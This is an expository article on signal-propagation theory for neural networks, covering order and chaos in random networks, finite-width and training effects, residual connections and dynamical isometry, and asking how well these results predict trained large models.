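# How far signal-propagation theory predicts the behaviour of trained large models

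## What the theory describes and what would count as a prediction

Signal-propagation theory calculates how information changes as it passes through a neural network that has random weights and has not yet been trained. It tracks the size of the numbers inside the network, the similarity between the numbers that two different inputs produce, and the size of the gradients that training relies on. Most people care about trained networks, especially the large transformers behind today's language models. We need both mathematics and experiments to determine how much we can learn about trained networks from untrained ones.

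### Layers, gradients and long products

A neural network is a chain of simple functions, its layers. In the plainest design, the fully connected network, layer $l$ takes the list of numbers $y^{l-1}$ from the layer before, multiplies it by a matrix of weights $W^l$, adds a list of offsets $b^l$ (the biases), and applies a fixed curve $\phi$ to each entry:

$$z^l = W^l y^{l-1} + b^l, \qquad y^l = \phi(z^l).$$

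The entries of $y^l$ are the layer's activations, and the entries of $z^l$ are its pre-activations. The number of entries is the layer's width, and the number of layers is the network's depth. Common choices of $\phi$ are tanh, which flattens out at −1 and 1, and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

Training changes the weights and biases. A loss $E$ measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples, and the gradient is the list of derivatives of $E$ with respect to every weight. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss; the learning rate sets the size of the step. Backpropagation is the method for computing all those derivatives in one sweep from the output back to the input. If $\delta^l_i$ stands for the derivative of the loss with respect to the pre-activation $z^l_i$, the sweep follows the rule

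$$\delta^l_i = \phi'(z^l_i) \sum_j W^{l+1}_{ji}\, \delta^{l+1}_j .$$

Each step backwards therefore multiplies the error by a weight matrix and by the slope of $\phi$. Together these form the transpose of the layer's Jacobian, the matrix that converts a small change in one layer's pre-activations into the resulting change in the next layer's. The product of the Jacobians over many layers determines both how a small change at the input grows or fades on its way forward and how the gradient grows or fades on its way back.

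Small changes in the factor at each layer have a large effect on the product over many layers. A factor of 0.9 per layer leaves about 0.00003 of the original signal after 100 layers, and a factor of 1.1 multiplies it by almost 14,000. In the first case, the early layers receive practically no gradient and hardly learn. This is the vanishing gradient problem, which Sepp Hochreiter identified in 1991. In the second case, the gradient explodes, and a single step can change the weights drastically and unpredictably. A real Jacobian is harder to control than a single number because it can stretch some directions while shrinking others.

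For an arbitrary network, the only way to know the product is to multiply it out. Random weights allow a shortcut. Before training, practitioners usually draw each weight independently from a distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma_w^2/N$, where $N$ is the width of the layer. Each pre-activation is then a sum of many independent random terms, and dividing by $N$ keeps that sum from growing merely because the layer is wide. In a wide layer the sum is close to a Gaussian with mean zero, so only its variance is left to find. That variance depends on the weights only through $\sigma_w^2$, and on the previous layer only through the average squared activation. One can therefore follow the variance from layer to layer without knowing the individual weights.

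Physicists call this style of reasoning mean-field theory. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole, Lahiri and colleagues, 2016) applied it to deep random networks and found a transition between order and chaos. *Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) extended it to gradients, with the additional assumption that the weights in the backward pass are independent of those in the forward pass. This assumption is strictly false, because the weights are the same, but it works well for wide random networks. Training also removes the justification for the main assumption, because trained weights depend on the data and on one another.

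The edge of chaos is the boundary between initial settings that make nearby inputs converge with depth and settings that make them diverge. On the ordered side, a picture of a 3 and a picture of an 8 end up as the same list of numbers, so the last layer can't tell them apart. On the chaotic side, two almost identical pictures of a 3 end up as lists that look unrelated.

Two other lines of work have confusingly similar names but are not about the variance of the initial weights. The "edge of stability" concerns optimisation. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) found that when gradient descent uses the whole training set at every step, the steepest curvature of the loss tends to rise until it reaches 2 divided by the learning rate, and then hovers there. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*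 (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) generalised the definition to the way language models are actually trained and found the effect prevalent but not universal in models of up to 787 million parameters. *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2024) concerns the complexity of training data. It found that GPT-2 models trained to predict more complex cellular automata, which are rows of cells that update by a fixed rule, did better on later reasoning and chess tasks, though some highly chaotic automata made poor training material.

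### The parts of a transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer architecture for machine translation. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, 512 numbers long in the paper's base model, and a stack of layers then updates all the vectors. Each layer has two sublayers, attention and an MLP. In a language model, a final matrix converts the updated vectors into probabilities for the next token.

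Attention moves information between tokens. It multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update one token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token it may draw on (in most language models, itself and the earlier ones), and a function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. The output is the average of the values under those weights. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, this reads

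$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. Several attention heads, each with its own matrices, run side by side; the base model had eight, with keys of length 64.

The divisor $\sqrt{d_k}$ is a small example of signal-propagation reasoning. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. Without the divisor, a typical score for vectors with 64 entries would be about 8 in size, and softmax would often put nearly all the weight on one token. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores make softmax's gradient tiny, and dividing by 8 brings the typical score back to about 1. Attention also has a problem that fully connected networks do not, called rank collapse, in which repeated averaging over tokens makes all the token vectors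 in a sequence point the same way.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small fully connected network with one hidden layer, which is 2,048 units wide in the base model. It processes each token separately, so only attention carries information between tokens.

Each sublayer adds its output to the vectors it receives. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream. If a sublayer computes $f(x)$, the Jacobian of $x + f(x)$ is the identity matrix plus the Jacobian of $f$. Backpropagation multiplies many such factors together, and the expanded product includes the identity as one of its terms, so the gradient can reach the first layer without passing through any sublayer. This prevents the simplest form of vanishing gradients, but the other terms can still add up to something large.

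The remaining part is layer normalisation, which rescales a vector $v$ to a standard size:

$$\mathrm{LN}(v) = \gamma\,\frac{v-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta .$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's own entries, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. The original transformer used the post-norm arrangement, in which each sublayer turns $x$ into $\mathrm{LN}(x + f(x))$. Later designs often use pre-norm, $x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$. Post-norm normalises the stream itself, so a gradient travelling down the stream must pass through every normalisation. Pre-norm leaves the stream itself unnormalised, so gradients can bypass the sublayers' normalisations, but the stream can also grow. *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) describes an extra normalisation after the last layer that controls the size of the final output.

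### Three kinds of claim

"This network propagates signals well" can be a claim about the network at initialisation, its trainability, or the trained model. Each claim needs different evidence, and papers often switch between them.

Claims about initialisation take the least compute to test, because the test needs no training, only random weights, a forward pass and a backward pass. If the measured gradients disagree with the theory's formula for them, the formula is wrong for that network. Schoenholz and colleagues built random networks 240 layers deep and 300 units wide, fed them MNIST images (handwritten digits), and measured the gradient at every layer for a range of weight variances. The gradients shrank or grew exponentially over many orders of magnitude, at close to the calculated rate. The match was worse near the edge of chaos, which they attributed mainly to the networks' finite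 size.

A network is trainable from a given initialisation if gradient descent can lower its loss at all, which only training runs can show. In *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) used mean-field theory to calculate that, at initialisation, the gradients for weights near the output are large in a post-norm transformer but well behaved in a pre-norm one. They inferred that post-norm models need warm-up, a period in which the learning rate climbs from nearly zero, and that pre-norm models do not. On a German-to-English translation task, a post-norm model trained with the Adam optimiser scored only 8.45 BLEU (a measure of overlap with human translations) without warm-up, against about 34 with it. Pre-norm models trained without warm-up reached results comparable to those of post-norm models trained with it.

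That is good evidence for the practical advice and somewhat weaker evidence for the explanation. The calculation assumed a single attention head and set the query and key matrices to zero, so that every token attended equally to every other. A rival account held that warm-up helps by stabilizing Adam's erratic early step sizes, but Xiong and colleagues showed that plain stochastic gradient descent needed warm-up too. Experiments on trainability have to rule out such alternatives, because a run can fail for reasons unrelated to the initial weights. Good initial propagation may also not be enough for the best training. *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks* (2023), a study of tanh networks along the edge of chaos, concludes that starting there is "necessary but not sufficient" for optimal trainability.

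Trainability does not determine how well a network performs on new data. Schoenholz and colleagues trained networks that fitted their training images perfectly, and these classified 98% of new images correctly on MNIST but only 55% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The researchers said that they were testing trainability and had not tried to optimise accuracy on new images.

A claim about the trained model needs measurements on trained models, preferably alongside random networks of the same design to show what training contributed. In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) made this comparison by measuring, at each layer, how distinct a document's tokens are from those of other documents and along how many directions the tokens within one document vary. Most of the 156 networks with random weights in their transformer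 blocks drifted with depth towards one of two extremes, depending on the scale of the weights: either the variation within a document collapsed, or the documents became hard to tell apart. Eight trained models from five families instead entered a region between these extremes, typically about a tenth of the way through the network, and stayed there. This finding concerns geometry, so a separate test of behaviour would be needed to tell whether a model in that region answers truthfully or refuses a dangerous request.

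Applying a result about initialisation to trained models requires a further argument, for example that training preserves the quantity in question, and a check that the argument holds. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) compares the representations of random and pretrained models for images and for text. Models with similar architectures start with similar local geometry, and training moves all of them far from their initial representations.

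Whether a result counts as a prediction also depends on whether the theory gave it before anyone measured it. Schoenholz and colleagues calculated, from the initial settings alone, a depth over which the similarity between two inputs settles to its limit. They then found that networks trained successfully up to roughly six times that depth. How the maximum trainable depth changes with the weight variance is a real prediction, since the theory fixed it in advance and the training runs could have contradicted it. The factor of six came from the experiments, and they had no explanation for it. Song and colleagues similarly located their middle region using the eight trained models themselves, so it becomes a prediction only when someone tests it on another model.

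## Order and chaos in random fully connected networks

Schoenholz and colleagues calculated their depth scale from two recursions, one for the size of a signal and one for the similarity between two signals. Poole and colleagues had derived both for fully connected networks earlier the same year.

### The size of one signal

Draw the weights as before, with variance $\sigma_w^2/N$ in layers that all have width $N$, and draw the biases with mean zero and variance $\sigma_b^2$. For one input, let $q^l$ be the average of $(z_i^l)^2$ over the neurons of layer $l$. Squaring one neuron's pre-activation, $\sum_j W_{ij}^l\, \phi(z_j^{l-1}) + b_i^l$, and averaging over the random weights removes every cross term, because different weights are independent and average to zero. Each squared term contributes $\sigma_w^2/N$ times $\phi(z_j^{l-1})^2$, and the bias contributes $\sigma_b^2$. In a wide network,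 the values $z_j^{l-1}$ follow a Gaussian with variance $q^{l-1}$ across the neurons of the previous layer, so an average over a Gaussian can replace the sum over neurons:

$$q^l = \sigma_w^2\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[\phi\!\left(\sqrt{q^{l-1}}\, g\right)^2\right] + \sigma_b^2 ,$$

where $g$ is a standard Gaussian variable and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over it.

With tanh, applying the formula layer after layer brings $q^l$ to a fixed value $q^*$. If there are no biases and $\sigma_w$ is below 1, that value is zero and the signal dies out. Larger weights expand small signals, while the flat ends of tanh limit large ones, so all signals settle at the same non-zero size. Poole and colleagues simulated tanh networks 1,000 neurons wide and found that the signal sizes closely matched the formula and often settled within four layers.

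### Whether two inputs converge or separate

Now feed in two inputs, $a$ and $b$, and let $q_{ab}^l$ be the average over neurons of the product of their pre-activations. The same steps give

$$q_{ab}^l = \sigma_w^2\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[\phi(u_a)\,\phi(u_b)\right] + \sigma_b^2 ,$$

where $u_a$ and $u_b$ are Gaussian variables with the variances and covariance of the previous layer. Dividing $q_{ab}^l$ by $\sqrt{q_{aa}^l q_{bb}^l}$ gives the correlation $c^l$, which is 1 when the two signals point the same way and 0 when they are orthogonal. The biases push the correlation up, because both inputs receive the same ones. In a tanh network, large weights push it down.

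Two identical inputs stay identical, so a correlation of 1 always reproduces itself. What matters is whether inputs that are almost identical move towards it or away from it. Near 1, and once the signals have reached the size $q^*$, each layer multiplies the gap $1-c$ by

$$\chi = \sigma_w^2\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[\phi'\!\left(\sqrt{q^*}\, g\right)^2\right].$$

This follows from how a layer changes a small difference $u$ between two signals. The layer multiplies $u$ by its Jacobian, whose entries are $W_{ij}\,\phi'(z_j)$. Squaring and averaging as before shows that this multiplies the squared length of $u$ by $\chi$ on average. Nearby inputs therefore converge if $\chi < 1$, in which case the network is ordered, and separate if $\chi > 1$, in which case it is chaotic. The edge of chaos is the set of pairs $(\sigma_w, \sigma_b)$ for which $\chi = 1$.

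Poole and colleagues found that correlations in tanh networks take about 20 layers to approach their limit, much longer than sizes do. When they fed in a circle of inputs, networks in the chaotic phase turned it into a tangled curve whose length grew exponentially with depth. A tanh network with a single hidden layer can lengthen the circle only in proportion to the square root of its width. These results show that deep random networks can compute very complicated functions, but not that gradient descent will find a useful one.

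Gradients depend on the same $\chi$ because backpropagation uses the transpose of the same Jacobian. Squaring the backpropagation rule and averaging gives

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[(\delta_i^l)^2\right] = \chi\; \mathbb{E}\!\left[(\delta_i^{l+1})^2\right]$$

when all layers have the same width. An ordered network therefore has vanishing gradients and a chaotic one has exploding gradients. Besides independent backward weights, the step needs a second assumption, which Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, state openly: that the gradient arriving at a layer is independent of the activations that feed into it. This is not true of a real network either, but they report that it works very well in practice. Also, $\chi$ is only an average over directions, so it does not show how evenly a layer treats them.

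### ReLU in numbers

ReLU makes the arithmetic easy. It keeps the positive half of a symmetric distribution, so the average of $\phi(z)^2$ is half the variance of $z$. With zero bias,

$$q^l = \frac{\sigma_w^2}{2}\, q^{l-1}.$$

If $\sigma_w^2 = 1.8$, each layer multiplies the variance by 0.9, so about 0.5% of it remains after 50 layers. If $\sigma_w^2 = 2.2$, the factor is 1.1, and the variance grows by a factor of about 117 over the same depth. The slope of ReLU is 1 for half the neurons and 0 for the rest, so $\chi$ is also $\sigma_w^2/2$, and squared gradients shrink or grow by the same factor per layer.

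Hanin and Rolnick (2018), in *How to Start Training*, proved that $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ also preserves the average squared length in ReLU networks of finite width. They pointed out that many standard software settings missed this value. One setting used the right Gaussian but cut it off at two standard deviations, which removes about 23% of the variance. Losing 23% at each of 50 layers would leave about three millionths of the squared length.

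Hanin and Rolnick then trained networks on MNIST and counted the passes through the data needed to reach 20% accuracy on test images, which is twice chance. A 100-layer network with good initial weights needed fewer passes than a 10-layer one, but when the initial weights were poor, it was more difficult to start training deeper networks.

Keeping the variance constant does not keep inputs distinct. For ReLU with zero bias, the correlation recursion has a closed form, which one can get from the kernel formula in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017):

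$$c^l = \frac{\sin\theta + (\pi - \theta)\cos\theta}{\pi}, \qquad \theta = \arccos c^{l-1}.$$

The correlation between two orthogonal inputs rises from 0 to 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two, 0.60 after three, and about 0.99 after 50. It rises because ReLU outputs are never negative, so the activations for any two inputs overlap.

The weight variance does not appear in this formula. With zero bias, changing $\sigma_w$ changes only the size of the signals, so no value of $\sigma_w$ makes a ReLU network increase the angle between two inputs. The word "chaotic" is therefore misleading for ReLU. When $\sigma_w^2$ exceeds 2, the distance between two signals grows because both signals grow.

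Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019), in *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training*, showed that the edge of chaos is a single point for ReLU, with zero bias and $\sigma_w^2 = 2$, but a curve for tanh. At the ReLU point, the gap $1-c^l$ approaches $9\pi^2/(2l^2)$ at large depth. For smooth activation functions such as tanh, the gap on the edge shrinks more slowly, in proportion to $1/l$, so inputs stay distinct through more layers.

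### From depth scale to trainable depth

Away from the edge of chaos, a tanh network loses information about its inputs exponentially with depth. Schoenholz and colleagues showed that the distance between the correlation of two inputs and its limit shrinks roughly as $e^{-l/\xi}$, where $l$ is the layer number and $\xi$ is the depth scale. On the ordered side, $\xi = -1/\ln\chi$. A network with $\chi = 0.9$ has a depth scale of about 9.5 layers, one with $\chi = 0.99$ has about 100, and at $\chi = 1$ the scale is infinite. On the chaotic side, the correlation settles below 1, and the slope of the recursion at that lower value determines $\xi$.

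To compare this with training, they trained networks 10 to 300 layers deep on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with $\sigma_w^2$ between 1 and 4 and $\sigma_b^2$ fixed at 0.05. Training lasted 200 to 14,000 steps and used plain stochastic gradient descent or RMSProp, which adapts the step size for each weight. On maps of training accuracy, the limit of six depth scales followed the boundary between networks that trained successfully and those that didn't, for both datasets and both optimisers. At that depth, only about 1/400 of the initial difference between two inputs remains.

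Vanishing gradients and converging inputs usually occur together, so these maps alone do not show which of them stops training. Dropout can separate the two explanations. It zeroes a random selection of activations at each training step, so even two copies of the same input end up different, and the depth scale for correlations stays finite at every weight variance. Gradient size can still be stable near the weight variance that separates order from chaos without dropout, so if gradient size set the limit, very deep networks should still train there. But dropping just 1% of activations limited training to about 100 layers, and the correlation scale was a good predictor of which networks trained. This is stronger evidence for the theory than the basic maps, because the two explanations predicted different outcomes.

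Because the maps show only training accuracy, they leave open whether starting near the edge also helps a network classify new images.

Pretorius, Eloff and colleagues (2019), in *If dropout limits trainable depth, does critical initialisation still matter?*, tested this on more than 12,000 ReLU networks of 2 to 20 layers. They trained each of 1,120 designs on four image datasets, starting from the critical weight variance and from several alternatives. Over a wide band of initial variances, they found no statistically significant difference in training speed or in the best accuracy on new images. Only networks with very small or very large initial weights did worse. Han (2025) found a similar result in a small test in *Weight Initialization and Variance Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks*, where a ReLU network with three hidden layers learned MNIST well for initial weight standard deviations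 anywhere between 0.01 and 0.1.

This is consistent with the theory. At $\sigma_w^2 = 1.8$, a 20-layer network still keeps 12% of its variance, and training can easily make up the loss. The edge of chaos is therefore mainly useful for avoiding failure in very deep networks, and a network of ordinary depth gains little from starting exactly on it.

### The Gaussian-process limit

These recursions do determine predictions on new data in one setting. If the layers are infinitely wide, a random network's outputs for any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, which makes the network a random function called a Gaussian process. Its covariance, or kernel, describes how similar the outputs for two inputs tend to be, and is given by the last layer's $q_{ab}$.

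A Gaussian process can learn from data without gradient descent. One takes the distribution of functions that the random network could compute, conditions it on the training examples, and gets the predictions by linear algebra. Lee and colleagues did this for MNIST and CIFAR-10. With 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images, the ReLU version classified 55.7% of test images correctly, against 53.1% for the best fully connected ReLU network they trained. As the trained networks got wider, their accuracy approached that of the Gaussian process.

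Lee and colleagues also varied the weight and bias variances and found the best test accuracy near the edge of chaos. Accuracy fell off more sharply away from the edge at greater depth. So the recursions can predict accuracy on new data, but only for a model whose kernel is fixed before it sees any data. Such a model can't learn new internal features, and people think learning them is much of what makes deep networks powerful.

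The infinite-width limit also rests on assumptions about how the layers widen and how much data there is. Lee and colleagues let the layers become infinitely wide one after another. *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018) treats layers that widen together, but has to assume particular growth rates. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) takes the width to infinity while the number of data points stays finite, but real training sets usually contain far more examples than a layer has neurons.

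### What finite width changes

In a real network, the average over neurons differs a little from its Gaussian value at every layer, and these errors accumulate. Hanin and Nica (2018), in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, worked out how much they matter for ReLU networks at $\sigma_w^2 = 2$. They took a small change at the input, passed it through all the layer Jacobians, and asked by what factor its squared length had changed, after correcting for any difference in width between input and output. The infinite-width answer is exactly 1. For a network of depth $L$ and constant width $N$, the logarithm of the factor is approximately Gaussian, with

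$$\text{mean} = -\frac{\beta}{2}, \qquad \text{variance} = \beta \approx \frac{5L}{N}.$$

With 50 layers of 1,000 neurons, $\beta$ is 0.25, and a typical network is off by a factor of about 1.6. With as many layers as neurons per layer, $\beta$ is 5. The factor still averages 1 over many random networks, but only because a few networks have enormous factors. The median network keeps about 8% of the squared length. A network with 100 layers of 10,000 neurons would typically be off by about 25%. The approximation therefore suits the proportions of large models, although this formula does not cover attention.

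The same ratio of depth to width, $L/N$, appears throughout the later work. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) finds that at the edge of chaos the finite-width corrections grow in proportion to $L/N$, and that the method of calculation fails once this ratio is large. *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies* (2022) calls $L/N$ the "effective network depth" because it measures how far a random network is from a Gaussian process. The breakdown comes sooner in a recurrent network, which applies the same weight matrix at every step. *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?* (2026) puts it at around $\sqrt{N}$ steps. For a width of 10,000, that is about 100 steps, whereas a feedforward network of the same width could have thousands of layers before the breakdown.

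*Sample Variance Decay in Randomly Initialized ReLU Networks* (2019) passed random inputs through 50-layer networks and measured how much the activations shared a common average instead of varying with the input. As the width rose from 30 to 3,000, the results approached the infinite-width prediction from below. Activations in the narrow networks therefore varied more with the input than the theory predicted, so finite width does not always make this collapse towards a common average worse.

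Finite width also affects training. Hanin and Rolnick proved that the unevenness of activation sizes across layers grows exponentially with the sum of $1/N$ over hidden layers of width $N$. They then built MNIST networks with layers of 30 and 10 neurons in various orders, and others with a constant width of 15. At a given depth, these networks all have the same sum, because $1/30 + 1/10 = 1/15 + 1/15$. As predicted, they started training at similar speeds, while networks with a constant width of 20 were faster at every depth. Hanin and Rolnick had identified the relevant quantity from theory in advance, but this test too measured only how quickly networks got above chance accuracy.

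### What training changes

Width cannot repair the other weakness, which is that training makes the weights depend on the data. For a single example, one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weight $W_{ij}^l$ by $-\eta\, \delta_i^l\, y_j^{l-1}$. If the same example comes through again, and its activations $y_j^{l-1}$ have not changed, this update shifts the pre-activation by

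$$-\eta\, \delta_i^l \sum_j \left(y_j^{l-1}\right)^2 .$$

The terms from the update all have the same sign, so their total grows like $N$ times a typical term. The terms from the initial random weights mostly cancel, so their total grows like $\sqrt{N}$ times a typical term. A change too small to notice in any single weight can therefore shift the pre-activation as much as all the random weights together. This is also why the right learning rate depends on width. Checking the variance of the trained weights is therefore not enough to justify the recursions, because the variance could be unchanged even though the independence is lost.

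In practice the variance changes too. Han trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style model and tracked the standard deviations of its query, key and value matrices. They grew quickly in the early layers and more slowly in the later ones before levelling off. In the layer Han plotted, most weights ended up near zero while a few became large.

Whether a wide network learns features depends partly on its depth. The neural tangent kernel describes how a gradient step on one example changes the output for another. In the standard infinite-width limit, the kernel stays fixed throughout training, which makes training easy to analyse. *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) shows that in ReLU networks that are both deep and wide, the kernel varies between random initialisations and changes during training. The depth-to-width ratio $L/N$ therefore also indicates how reliable the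 fixed-kernel approximation is.

### Residual connections

Residual connections add the identity to each layer's Jacobian, which changes the recursions. For their simplest residual design, Yang and Schoenholz replaced the backward factor $\chi$ with

$$1 + \sigma_w^2\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[\phi'\!\left(\sqrt{q^l}\, g\right)^2\right].$$

This is never below 1, so the gradients can't vanish on average. They can still explode, at a rate that depends on the activation function.

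With tanh, each layer adds a bounded amount to the signal, so its variance grows in proportion to depth. This growth pushes more neurons onto the flat ends of tanh, and the average squared slope falls like $1/\sqrt{l}$. The product of $L$ factors of the form $1 + k/\sqrt{l}$, where $k$ is a constant, is roughly $e^{2k\sqrt{L}}$. Quadrupling the depth therefore only doubles the exponent, which would quadruple in a plain chaotic network. Correlations also settle much more slowly. In the simplest design, the distance from the limit shrinks like $l^{-0.36}$, which is about 0.19 at 100 layers.

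ReLU does not level off for large inputs, so each layer adds an amount proportional to the signal it receives, and the growth remains exponential. In one set of simulations, values in Yang and Schoenholz's ReLU residual networks exceeded the largest number the computer could store after about 100 layers. Multiplying each layer's output by a small number before adding it prevents this. Hanin and Rolnick proved that the average squared length grows exponentially with the sum of these multipliers, so the length stays bounded if the sum does. Bounding the sum also removes the large variation between layers, even if the layers are narrow. This may help explain why deep, fairly narrow residual networks are easier to train than plain ones.

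Yang and Schoenholz also compared their calculations with accuracy on MNIST test images. For tanh residual networks, the largest weight variance that still gave the best accuracy fell in inverse proportion to depth, along a line of constant predicted gradient growth. For ReLU residual networks, accuracy instead depended on how far apart the random network kept two inputs, as long as the numbers did not overflow. The theory supplied both quantities, but experiments were needed to show which one mattered for each activation function. The networks had no convolutions or normalisation. *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) has since extended this kind of calculation to transformers with attention and layer normalisation.

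## Dynamical isometry and the spread of singular values

On the edge of chaos, gradients keep their size only on average over all directions. A layer can meet this condition by stretching a few directions a lot and shrinking the rest almost to nothing. After many such layers, most of the information in the gradient is lost.

Singular values describe this spread. A matrix turns a sphere of radius 1 into an ellipsoid, and its singular values are the lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes, so each is the factor by which the matrix stretches one direction. The mean of their squares is the average factor by which the matrix multiplies the squared length of a random vector. For one layer's Jacobian this mean is $\chi$, and for the Jacobian of $L$ layers together it is $\chi^L$. If $\chi = 1$, the mean stays at 1 at any depth, even if the individual singular values change.

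### Matrices that preserve length only on average

Suppose three matrices each multiply four entries of an eight-entry vector by $\sqrt{2}$ and set the other four to zero. The first keeps entries 1, 2, 3 and 4, the second keeps 1, 2, 5 and 6, and the third keeps 1, 3, 5 and 7.

| Matrices applied | Squared singular values of the product | Average |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
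| First and second | 4, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| All three | 8, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |

The average stays the same, but together the three matrices make a gradient along the first entry 2.8 times as long and reduce a gradient along any of the other seven entries to zero.

The zeros in this example are placed to do the most damage. Products of random matrices lose directions more slowly. *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry* (Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli, 2017) shows that for a product of $L$ Gaussian matrices of large width $N$, with entries of variance $1/N$, the squared singular values have mean 1 and variance $L$. The largest squared singular value is $(L+1)^{L+1}/L^L$, which is 4 for a single matrix, about 29 for ten and about 273 for a hundred. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) had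 earlier reported simulations of such products at width 1,000. As depth increased, most singular values became vanishingly small, while a few were very large.

Orthogonal matrices avoid the problem. They only rotate or reflect vectors, so all their singular values are exactly 1, and their products are orthogonal too. Gaussian and orthogonal weights of the same variance give the same $\chi$, so they have the same edge of chaos. They differ only in how unevenly the layers stretch different directions.

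### Learning speed in deep linear networks

Saxe and colleagues introduced the term dynamical isometry for when as many of the full Jacobian's singular values as possible are close to a single constant. They studied it in linear networks, which have no activation function. A stack of linear layers can compute only what a single matrix can, but gradient descent on the stack is still complicated because the output depends on the product of all the weight matrices.

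They solved the training equations for special initial weights that let the network learn each association between an input pattern and an output pattern independently. Let $s$ be the strength of one association in the data and $u$ its current strength in the network. For large depth $L$,

$$\tau \frac{du}{dt} \approx L\, u^2 (s-u),$$

where $\tau$ is the inverse of the learning rate. Because of the factor $u^2$, an association that starts near zero learns extremely slowly at first, and the time it needs is roughly proportional to one over its initial strength. The largest usable learning rate shrinks in proportion to $1/L$, which cancels the factor $L$. The number of training steps therefore need not grow with depth, provided that the associations do not start out weak.

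Gaussian weights don't satisfy the special assumption, but the equation suggests why they train slowly, since their product has almost no strength in most directions. To test this, Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks of up to 100 layers on MNIST, tuning the learning rate separately for each depth. With independent random weights, scaled to preserve length on average, deeper networks needed more steps to reach a fixed training error. With random orthogonal weights, the number of steps did not depend on depth, although each step still took more computation in a deeper network. The difference between the two initializations was modest at about six layers, a typical depth for large applications at the time.

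### Why tanh networks can be isometric and ReLU networks cannot

In a nonlinear network, each layer's Jacobian also includes the slopes of the activation function, which can break isometry even if the weights are orthogonal.

Pennington and colleagues calculated the spread of the singular values using free probability, a branch of mathematics that deals with products of large random matrices. They converted the distribution of each matrix's squared singular values into a function called the S-transform, multiplied the S-transforms to get that of the product, and converted back to get the full distribution for the deep network. The singular values in simulations of networks 1,000 neurons wide closely matched this calculation.

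The result is simplest for activation functions whose slope is always 0 or 1. ReLU is one, and hard tanh, a straight line clipped at −1 and 1, is another. Let $p$ be the fraction of neurons with slope 1. On the edge of chaos, the variance of the squared singular values is

$$\frac{L}{p} \ \text{ for Gaussian weights}, \qquad \frac{1-p}{p}\,L \ \text{ for orthogonal weights}.$$

With Gaussian weights, the variance is at least $L$ for any activation function, but with orthogonal weights it can be small if $p$ is close to 1.

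ReLU fixes $p$ at one half, whatever the size of the signal. Each layer discards half the directions and has to double the squared length of the rest to compensate, much like the small matrices above. Hard tanh has slope 1 wherever the pre-activation lies between −1 and 1. Moving along the edge of chaos towards smaller signals puts nearly all the neurons in that range. For 200 layers, the formulas give:

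| Activation function | Variance with Gaussian weights | Variance with orthogonal weights |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, $p = 0.5$ | 400 | 200 |
| Hard tanh, $p = 0.995$ | 201 | 1 |

The largest singular value is about 23 in the orthogonal ReLU network and about 1.7 in the orthogonal hard-tanh network. But the hard-tanh network is almost linear when training starts, so training has to create the nonlinearity that makes depth useful.

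Pennington and colleagues then trained networks of 200 layers and width 400 on CIFAR-10. All started on the edge of chaos, so differences in speed could not come from the average gradient size. An orthogonal tanh network with $\sigma_w^2 = 1.05$ learned several orders of magnitude faster than a ReLU network. Replacing its orthogonal weights with Gaussian ones made it learn much more slowly. The same replacement made little difference to ReLU networks or to tanh networks with $\sigma_w^2 = 2$, as the theory predicted. The networks ranked the same in learning speed under all four optimisers, each with its own tuned learning rate.

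This is good evidence that the spread of singular values affects training speed in very deep plain networks. For orthogonal tanh networks, the number of steps needed to reach 25% accuracy grew only as the square root of depth, although 25% is a low threshold for a ten-class task.

Isometry also lasted for some time into training. Networks with a small but non-zero signal size $q^*$ were not perfectly isometric at the start, but they preserved isometry better later on, learned fastest and reached the highest test accuracy.

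### Ten thousand layers

Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, applied these ideas to convolutional networks, which use the same small grid of weights, called a kernel, at every position in an image. They found that the boundary between order and chaos is the same as for fully connected networks, but that ordinary random kernels cause an additional problem. Each layer mixes neighbouring positions, which over many layers acts like repeated blurring, so spatial detail fades even on the edge of chaos.

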